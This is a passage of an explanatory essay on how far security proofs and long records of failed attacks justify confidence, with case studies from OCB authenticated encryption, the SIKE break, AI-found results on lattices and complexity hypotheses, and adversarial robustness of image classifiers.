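### Fourteen years without an attack

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". In January 2019 the responsible ISO committee announced that OCB2 should no longer be used (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2019), and the next edition of the standard omitted it (ISO/IEC, 2020). The practical damage is hard to judge because patents had kept OCB2 out of most open-source libraries, so any affected products were probably commercial ones that outsiders can't easily identify. OCB's designers had already moved on to a successor, OCB3, and say that nobody on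 the committee told them of the plan to standardise OCB2.

The flaw lasted so long partly because it lay in how the two halves of the proof were combined, not in either half. Rogaway's version of the forgery game also ended when the attacker produced a forgery, so the decryption that breaks the rules took place after the game was over and was easy to forget. The designers later blamed an awkward notation, which did not treat a marker for single or double masking as part of a permutation's identity. A 2013 paper by Kazumaro Aoki and Kan Yasuda offered another security proof for all three versions of OCB, and it was also wrong about OCB2.

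The proof probably also discouraged people from attacking OCB2. Earlier attacks on the OCB family either needed about 300 exabytes of data under one key, at which point the theorem no longer guarantees security, or assumed misuse such as repeated nonces. Fourteen years without a break in normal use were weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because most of the people able to find a break, including those who eventually did, thought the proof had ruled it out. The discoverers were rereading the proof for educational purposes when they noticed what seemed a tiny crack, and they tried several times to repair it before they turned it into an attack.

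The same attack fails against OCB1 and OCB3. OCB1 gives the last block a clearly separate mask. OCB3 treats a full last block like any other and has a separate mask for a short one. Masking the last block twice repairs OCB2 and adds only one XOR per message. Inoue and colleagues proved the repaired version secure.

OCB3's proof also depended on an unstated condition. Liénardy and Lafitte showed in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2023) that one lemma holds only if a certain value computed from the nonce is never zero, and nonces shorter than 6 bits make it zero. With an empty nonce, a single forgery attempt succeeds with probability 1/8, although the theorem put the limit below 2^−121. The practical risk is much smaller than with OCB2. Software that counts nonces in whole bytes is exposed only if it allows an empty one, and the designers had recommended 12 bytes in a footnote.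 But the internet standard for OCB3 set no minimum length, and the widely used library Bouncy Castle accepted empty nonces.

A third example, the variant XOCB, presented in 2023, is more embarrassing because two of its six designers, Inoue and Minematsu, were very careful readers who knew exactly how OCB2 had failed, yet they made a comparable mistake. The XOCB proof assigns probability zero to an event that an attacker can easily bring about. Liénardy, in *Padding-based forgeries in the mode XOCB*, points out that a message with a short last block and the same message with its padding written out get the same tag, so anyone who has the tag of one can try to pass off the other as genuine.

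### How much are such proofs worth?

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians known for their work on elliptic-curve cryptography, had by then been criticising security proofs for more than a decade. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argue that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is "often of limited relevance here" and frequently produces misleading papers, though they acknowledge that some of the results agree with common sense.

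They object to loose reductions, because a theorem with a loss of 2^60 may be valid and still guarantee nothing at the key sizes people use. They also object to definitions that leave out what real attackers do. Their 2019 overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, gives as examples side channels, such as the time or power a device uses, and the padding in SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic. Some servers reacted differently to bad padding than to a bad tag, and attackers used the difference to decrypt messages. The usual definition doesn't cover this attack because it assumes the receiver rejects both in the same way.

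The sharpest dispute was about errors in proofs. In February 2012 Koblitz and Menezes announced a "fundamental flaw" in Mihir Bellare's 2006 proof for HMAC, a widely used authentication method, and wrote that the guarantee left after removing it had little practical value. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) collected the reactions. Bellare objected strongly to the word "flaw". Yehuda Lindell wrote that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever", because the proof used the non-uniform model, which the critics seemed not to know. Jonathan Katz shared other researchers' concern that Menezes was to give an invited talk at Eurocrypt, a leading conference.

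The non-uniform model includes attackers that depend on advice that exists but that nobody knows how to find. A reduction may then turn a realistic attack on HMAC into an attack on the underlying function that no one could carry out. The logic is valid, so Lindell was right that this was not an error. But Koblitz and Menezes had a point about the size of the guarantee. The theorem has to assume that the function resists attackers with unfindable advice, and such attackers can do considerably better than any attack people know how to build.

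In 2006 Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, had answered an early version of their first paper by saying that it rested on philosophical errors and misconceptions about the field. The usual defence of security proofs is more practical. Without a definition of security, people can't agree on what counts as a break, and reductions let cryptanalysts concentrate on a few problems, such as breaking AES, instead of examining every new scheme from scratch.

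OCB2 supports one of the complaints very well and the others hardly at all. Its definition of security was good and its claimed bound was tight, but nobody had checked the proof properly. This is fairly common. Inoue and Minematsu list several other authenticated encryption schemes with faulty proofs, including EAX-prime, which attackers could break, and GCM, whose security others re-established by repairing the proof. The case also gives the defenders some support, because the failed step showed exactly which two messages to try, and readers could find the attack from the proof as soon as they doubted it. Inoue and Minematsu still call Rogaway's approach invaluable, and they ask for better checking.

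### What a machine would have caught

Programs such as EasyCrypt and CryptoVerif can check proofs written as sequences of games, and they would very likely have rejected all three faulty OCB proofs. To join the two halves of the OCB2 proof, a user would have had to prove that the constructed attacker obeys the masking rules, and no such proof exists. The other two proofs would have failed in the same way, OCB3's at the missing condition on its nonces and XOCB's at the event wrongly given probability zero.

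A check's value depends heavily on how faithfully the user describes the scheme to the checker. Someone formalising OCB3 might sensibly fix the nonce at 12 bytes, as the designers advised. The theorem would then be true and the checker would accept it, but libraries that followed the internet standard could still accept an empty nonce. Similarly, the ISO standard that contained OCB2 described another method, encrypt-then-MAC, so badly that the result was insecure, although the general theorem about that method is correct.

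Checking would not have settled the HMAC dispute either. A checker can confirm that a bound follows from an assumption, but people still have to decide whether the assumption is plausible and whether the bound is small enough to matter. A checked proof of a scheme also doesn't cover the program that implements it. For instance, a proof about FrodoKEM would not have revealed the packing mistake in the AI-written code.

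## Hardness assumptions: SIKE in 2022 and lattice problems in 2026

An error-free security proof can still depend on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard mainly because able people have tried to solve it and failed, so the guarantee rests on those failed attempts. They can't easily prove the problem is hard, because for most of the problems in use, such a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

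### SIKE: eleven years, then an hour

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line, designed to resist quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo had published the underlying scheme, SIDH, in 2011. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose post-quantum standards. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had posted a program that recovered SIKE's secret keys.

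A user named Doge Protocol (2022) relayed news of the attack and its running times to NIST's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. On a single processor core, the program took 62 minutes at the lowest proposed security level and 20 hours 37 minutes at the highest. According to Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, the number of steps in the best general attack until then grew with the fourth root of a large prime p. At the lowest level, p has 434 bits, so that earlier attack needed roughly 2^108 steps.

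SIDH uses elliptic curves and isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another. One party, Bob, starts at a public curve and takes a secret path of about 137 steps, with three choices at nearly every step. He publishes the curve where he ends up. Finding the path from its two ends alone seems to be hard, but Bob must also publish where his path sends two particular points, because the other party, Alice, can't compute the shared key without that information.

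Castryck and Decru used those points to check a guess about the first step or two of the path without knowing the rest. Sutherland (2022) explains the test in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. The attacker pairs Bob's final curve with another curve, computed from the guess, to make a two-dimensional object. The published points then determine a walk from that object to others of the same kind. A right guess always leads to another pair of curves, by a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, but a wrong guess practically never does, because only about 10 in p of the possible destinations are pairs. The attacker can therefore confirm the path piece by piece. At the lowest security level, this takes roughly 300 tests instead of a search through 3^137 paths.

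So the key mathematics in the attack was 14 years older than SIDH itself. It came from the study of surfaces, and probably few of the people attacking SIDH knew that literature well. But Sutherland notes that the extra points had always been a concern, and earlier attacks had succeeded against variants with lopsided parameters and against users who reused the same key. Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland, told StatNano (2022) that people had naturally worried about undiscovered attacks "and they were right".

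Supporters had nevertheless given the clean record a lot of weight. Costello's *The Case for SIKE* listed ten arguments for the scheme, starting with "A decade unscathed". He warned his audience of a "strong partisan bias" and quoted a NIST scientist who called the problem relatively new and asked, "Who knows here?" A decade without a break was weak evidence of security, because the searchers shared a set of tools with which they could not have found this attack, however long they tried.

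An attempt to save the scheme lasted eleven days. Jao called the attack legitimate and very impressive. He said a randomly chosen starting curve might stop it, but cautioned that attacks only get better. On 10 August, the cryptographer Chris Peikert told the mailing list about a two-page paper that claimed to break that version too.

### Linear equations with errors

NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems instead. The best known is learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to solve a set of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong.

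A small example shows why errors matter. Suppose the secret is x = 12 and y = 35, and all arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The exact equations are 5x + 8y = 49 and 31x + 2y = 54, and anyone can solve them by eliminating one unknown. If the 49 becomes 50 and the 54 becomes 53, the same method gives x = 25 and y = 27, far from the secret, because elimination multiplies the errors too. With two unknowns, a solver could still try all 9,409 pairs against a few more equations, but real schemes have hundreds of unknowns, which is too many for trying every combination.

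The right-hand sides that would be possible without errors form a lattice, a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The solver has to find the grid point closest to the published right-hand side.

In the unstructured version of the problem, every coefficient is random, which is safe but slow. The structured version arranges the coefficients in square blocks, where each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps around. The smallest version of ML-KEM, NIST's standard for exchanging keys, has a table of 512 by 512 coefficients made of four such blocks, so just 1,024 numbers describe all 262,144 entries. Cryptographers call the resulting grid a module lattice. Its degree n is the width of a block, and its rank k is the number of blocks along one side, so this version has n = 256 and k = 2.

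The structure could also help an attacker, but for years it didn't seem to. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones. The belief that the structure does no harm therefore rested on a second null result.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

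On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors. Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

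CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. With base-2 logarithms, n^(c × log n) equals 2^(c × (log n)²). Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about 27%. Against an attack that takes exponential time, doubling n would double the exponent. Larger blocks therefore buy much less protection from a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed.

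None of this endangers ML-KEM, or NIST's signature standard ML-DSA, at the sizes people use. The constants in the attack's exponent are enormous, and CIRG estimates that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The attack is much slower than the best earlier ones, which are already far from practical. Its speed-up appears as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256. They reach higher security levels by raising k, which makes the attack's exponent larger. Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advises users of these standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys or algorithms is more likely to expose their data than the attack is.

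CIRG expects someone to improve the attack in the near future, but considers it an open question whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It does not say that it has less confidence in structured lattices. Otto reports that the findings did make Anthropic somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run, although the company still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

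Three of Anthropic's papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not. CIRG regards this as "meaningful evidence" that the main unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers.

It is reasonable to count this failure as evidence because the same effort had just succeeded on a neighbouring problem, structured lattices. That success serves as a positive control, since it shows that the models can find attacks that specialists had missed. The control is only rough because the successful attack exploits algebraic structure, which unstructured lattices lack. The models may be much worse at finding whatever other weaknesses an unstructured lattice might have.

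Human researchers had also raised a false alarm about unstructured lattices earlier in the year. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) announced a method that would have solved learning with errors. A blogger wrote about it in a post titled *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* and later added "update: No!" to the question.

### Three hypotheses that fell in October

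Researchers in theoretical computer science had built a large body of work on a few hardness assumptions, which are hypotheses about how fast certain problems can be solved. In October 2026, before the lattice papers appeared, AI models refuted three of the best known.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. After decades of work had improved these times only slightly, researchers adopted the hypothesis that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, and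 Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm.

Like the attack on SIKE, Claude's algorithm relies on older mathematics. It adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity of Arnold Schönhage from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Once the right identity was known, others could work with it quickly, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) came out the same month.

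Reductions had made the evidence look stronger than it was. 3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to a third problem, which asks which edges of a sparse network lie in triangles. A fast method for the triangle problem would therefore give fast methods for two famous problems on which everyone had failed, so many researchers came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. When Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, the same reductions turned it into fast methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. Decades of failure on these problems had looked like independent evidence of hardness, but one idea overturned all of it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams still call the result a great success for their field, because the hypotheses "were made to be tested" and the connections between the problems remain.

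The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has at most three variables. The hypothesis held that the worst cases take exponential time (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output (roughly a hundred long books), and Anthropic had the result formalised in Lean. An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result.

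These refutations have almost no practical effect. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and the new method's overheads would far outweigh that saving. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit into a computer.

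These hypotheses were also easier targets than an encryption scheme. Any improvement in the exponent refutes the 3SUM hypothesis, while a scheme with a comfortable margin survives an attack that is slightly faster than expected. The October results therefore don't imply that cryptography is about to fail, but they show that experts can be badly wrong to rely on a long record of failed attempts. The results have already affected cryptography in a small way. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

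### What old failures are worth against a stronger searcher

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a more serious problem. Through tests of unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently found weaknesses in cryptography that internet security depends on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in particular programs, and in the statement's words they "have always existed". They are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected systems, but said they would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the US and British authorities' goal is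 the start of 2031.

If the weaknesses have always existed, every earlier search missed them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported two other attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other is a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither affects systems in use.

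Invented numbers can show what changes when a better searcher arrives. Suppose a problem had a 50% chance of having an efficient solution, and decades of human work had an 80% chance of finding one if it existed. If that work found none, there is still a 17% chance that one exists, as with the 80% search described earlier. The arrival of AI models doesn't change this figure, because the old attempts are still just as informative about the mathematics.

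A model that can find solutions people miss increases the danger. Any solution that remains after decades of work is probably one that human methods tend to miss. As long as attackers resembled the people who had already tried, they were likely to miss it too, so the scheme was safe in practice even if its assumption was false. Now suppose a model can find half of the solutions that people missed. The chance that the scheme has a weakness the model can find is about 8%, and the record of failed human attempts gives no further protection against it. If someone runs the model on the problem and it fails, the chance that a solution exists at all drops from 17% to 9%.

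So decades of failed attacks supported both the belief that no attack exists and the belief that nobody will find one soon. As those searching for attacks become more capable, the second belief weakens much more than the first. A new attack would do the most damage to encryption, because an adversary can record messages now and decrypt them later, whereas a signature scheme needs to resist attacks only until its users replace it.

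People have searched for attacks more thoroughly in some cases than in others. Only a small community studied SIDH, for eleven years, and 80% would clearly have been too high an estimate of its detection rate. Far more people have attacked AES, over a longer time and with more varied methods. The failures of SIKE and 3SUM therefore don't justify lowering confidence in every assumption by the same amount.

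### Planning for a false assumption

Most of the recommendations since November are meant to limit the damage when an assumption turns out to be false. CIRG advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Costello's talk had also promoted hybrids for SIKE. A user who had combined SIKE with an ordinary elliptic-curve scheme would still have been protected against ordinary computers after July 2022.

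Another recommendation is to build systems whose schemes are easy to replace. Eli Ben-Sasson makes a similar case in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), and suggests relying more on hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints and have fewer patterns that AI might exploit. He has a stake in this, as he runs StarkWare and co-invented a hash-based proof system. Hash functions work well for signatures, but nobody knows how to build practical public-key encryption from them alone, so they can't replace ML-KEM.

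CIRG also wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already picked HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, but how much diversity it adds is debatable. In the Doge Protocol thread of 2022, after SIKE was broken, the cryptographer Jacob Alperin-Sheriff objected that HQC still resembled the lattice schemes in its conceptual design. The objection is fair, because HQC also hides a secret behind linear equations with errors, and its codes have a repeating structure of their own. This doesn't mean Anthropic's attack would work on HQC. But a hybrid of two schemes that each have a 5% chance of failing has a 0.25% chance of failing only if the failures are independent, and the triangle problem showed that one discovery can break assumptions that looked separate.

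Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, is optimistic. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and evolve after new discoveries, not from the mere absence of attacks. She welcomes AI as a new tool for that scrutiny and opposes slowing the research because adversaries could make the same discoveries. The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted. Much of homomorphic encryption depends on lattice problems being hard, so she has a commercial interest in people continuing to trust that they are.

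Her distinction is useful, although withstanding scrutiny is still a null result. It differs from a mere absence of attacks only if we know that capable people or models really tried. Outsiders currently seldom know this about AI, because labs announce the problems their models solve and say much less about the ones they don't. A scheme that survives a model's attack gains little support if the model attacked only two schemes and broke the other. It gains more if the model broke one of fifty after similar effort on each, provided that the model was capable of breaking schemes of its kind.

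CIRG therefore asks the labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers have never had such a record of human attempts, most of which are abandoned and never published. Labs could add positive controls by setting their models to attack schemes with known breaks, though breaking SIKE again would prove little if a model's training data covers Kani's theorem and SIKE. The controls would need weaknesses that are not in the training data, such as recent unpublished ones. The weaknesses in the December statement might serve, but Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to them and are publishing neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery.

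## Image classifiers: broken defences and certified ones

Research on image classifiers comes closer to having a public record of failed attacks than cryptography, which has none, because researchers usually release working code with a defence and others then attack it. The field also has proofs, so we can compare what proofs and failed attacks show about the same set of images.

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to people, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually measure the alteration by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is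 the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker who knows the network's weights can find such pictures using projected gradient descent. This method changes the picture to increase the network's error, whereas training changes the weights to reduce it. At each step, the attacker moves each colour value slightly in the direction indicated by the gradient, then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. The attack may take thousands of steps, and it usually succeeds against an undefended network.

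### Why the designers' attacks found nothing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers claimed that all nine withstood attackers with full knowledge of the network, but offered no proofs. The three researchers broke six defences completely and a seventh partly, while staying within the designers' limits on how much a picture could be changed. On their own, the six classified between 0% and 9% of attacked pictures correctly, and the seventh 55%.

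The designers' own attacks had failed because all seven defences spoiled the gradient. Some first cleaned the picture with an operation that has no usable derivative. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, even though adversarial examples are as close to the original picture as before. Because a cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally when computing the network's answer but treated it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting directions are slightly wrong, but over many steps they are good enough for the attack to work. For defences that alter the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

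The paper also lists signs that an attack is failing because the attack itself is flawed. The easiest check, a positive control, is to remove the limit on how much the attack may change a picture. Without that limit, an attacker can turn a dog into a cat, so every classifier must fail. If the attack still doesn't succeed every time, it is a poor attack, and its failures under a small limit are little evidence that the classifier is safe.

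The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The version by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly, consistent with its designers' claims. The attackers' failure to break this defence is much stronger evidence than the designers' own failures, because the attackers had just broken seven others.

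By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 of these defences from three top conferences and broke them all. In most cases, the defended network then did no better than a baseline model. The designers of 12 defences accepted the results, and the designers of the 13th didn't reply.

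The attackers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Some designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't reliably indicate a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have missed the adversarial examples. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture then make the network's outputs jump, which deliberately makes the gradient useless. But an attacker can work without gradients by observing how the classifier's scores change from one trial picture to the next.

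The rule that the field had adopted by then was that a failed attack counts as evidence only if it was adaptive. The 2020 results show that the rule is necessary but too easy to satisfy. They don't tell us how often designers catch flaws in their own work, since a designer whose attack succeeds will probably not publish the defence. They do suggest that a clean result in a published paper was worth very little. (Had the 13 been a random sample, up to about a fifth of all such defences could still plausibly have been sound. The attackers picked them to illustrate different strategies, though before knowing which would fall.)

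Tramèr and colleagues maintain that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but the standard test today is automatic. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in its main category for CIFAR-10, the set of small images that the privacy researchers also used. Using the same attacks makes scores comparable but can miss weaknesses specific to one defence, so RobustBench's organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

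### A certificate from random noise

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) contrasts certificates with RobustBench scores. A certificate is a guarantee about one picture, so a single adversarial example within the stated distance would refute it. No single adversarial example can refute a RobustBench score, because the score is an average that already allows for failures.

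The best-known way to produce certificates for large networks is randomized smoothing. Other researchers had proposed it with weaker guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible one. The method works with any classifier f. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often. If f answers "dog" for 99% of the noisy copies, a small change to the picture can't alter the result, because the noisy copies of the original and changed pictures are largely the same.

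The theorem states how small the change must be. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the top class, and p_B an upper bound for every other class. The answer then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

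The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these numbers. This classifier answers "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies, and the other 1% are those furthest in the direction the attacker moves the picture, so its "dog" region ends at a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. Moving the picture a distance d towards that boundary reduces the share of "dog" answers to Φ(2.33 − d/σ). That is 91% at d = 0.5, 63% at d = 1 and half at d = 1.16, where the certificate ends. Every other classifier that fits the numbers does at least as well. The proof does not depend on how f works, so f can be a network of any size.

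On this scale, where colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 1.16 covers a shift of 5 steps in every value, but not 8.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is a statistical result. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its probability. If the classifier labels about 99,100 of those "dog", one can be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least 0.99. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which means up to ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10.

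The rule of three also applies here, with a stricter confidence level. If all 100,000 copies agree, other answers could still have a probability of about 6.9 in 100,000, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. The bound is valid because the person who issues the certificate, not the attacker, draws the noise. The theorem then turns this bound into a guarantee against every change an attacker could choose within the radius.

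Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% at radius 2, so progress at that radius has been slow. Classifying a picture in everyday use takes far fewer copies than certifying it, and the classifier abstains when the vote is too close. The theorem doesn't rule out abstention, so an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can sometimes make the classifier abstain by bringing the vote near a tie.

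### Bounds computed from the weights

Other methods prove robustness directly from a network's weights. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts from the range that each colour value can take within the attacker's limit. It then works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no adversarial example exists within the limit.

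The ranges are often too wide. Suppose a network has one input x between 4 and 6 and two neurons that each copy it. The output is 1 plus the first neuron minus the second, and a positive output means "dog". The output is always 1, so the network is robust. But the method treats the two neurons as if they could vary separately, so it puts the output between −1 and 3 and can't prove that it is positive. If the input range is cut into four pieces of width 0.5, the method puts the output between 0.5 and 1.5 on each piece, which proves that the network is robust.

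Complete verifiers keep splitting a problem in this way until they find either a proof or an adversarial example. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially. Halving the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture just once would create 2^3072 pieces, so on larger networks verifiers usually split on whether individual neurons are active.

Training the network to keep the ranges narrow helps. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) distinguish adversarial training from certified training by which bound on the worst possible error each reduces. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst picture an attack has found, which is a lower bound, while certified training reduces an upper bound, such as the one from interval propagation. The best current methods combine the two. Networks trained only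 adversarially are usually more accurate, but verifiers can rarely prove much about them.

### Certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks trained with state-of-the-art certified training and checked with a complete verifier. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test pictures. "Undecided" is the share of pictures on which it ran out of time.

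| Network | ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Accuracy under attack is about twice as high. At the same limit of 8/255, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a model that classifies 71.1% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack. The record must be somewhat higher, because that list omits the model that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists as first on RobustBench.

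The 35.49% and 71.1% figures belong to different networks, so the gap between them is mostly not a measure of how pessimistic proofs are or how many attacks remain undiscovered. For the certified network, the verifier settled all but 1.34% of the pictures. Its true accuracy against a perfect attacker therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, and weakness in the proof explains hardly any of the gap. Most of the gap is accuracy lost by making a network provable. The certified network gets only 57.19% of unaltered pictures right, whereas one of the RobustBench models listed in *Auto-ART* (2026) gets 91.10% right, and 65.87% under attack.

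The 71.1% figure is only an upper limit on that model's true robustness, and there is no useful lower limit. A better attack would have to succeed on half of the pictures that survive AutoAttack before the certified network became more robust. Such an attack seems unlikely, since this kind of training has held up since 2018 far better than the defences that spoiled gradients. But Melis and colleagues caution that such networks often do worse against stronger or adaptive attacks, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack that strong. Someone who needs a classifier that works well today would choose the 71.1% model, though the certified network has the advantage if the attacker may be much more capable than anyone who has tried so far.

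Weak proofs account for part of the gap at smaller distances. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but its true robustness could be as high as 74.61%, while the standard network's is at most 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust and merely harder to verify. The paper on hybrid convolutions calls certificates pessimistic "by design" after plotting certified ℓ2 accuracy against accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, and some of the gap it shows may also come from comparing different kinds of distance.

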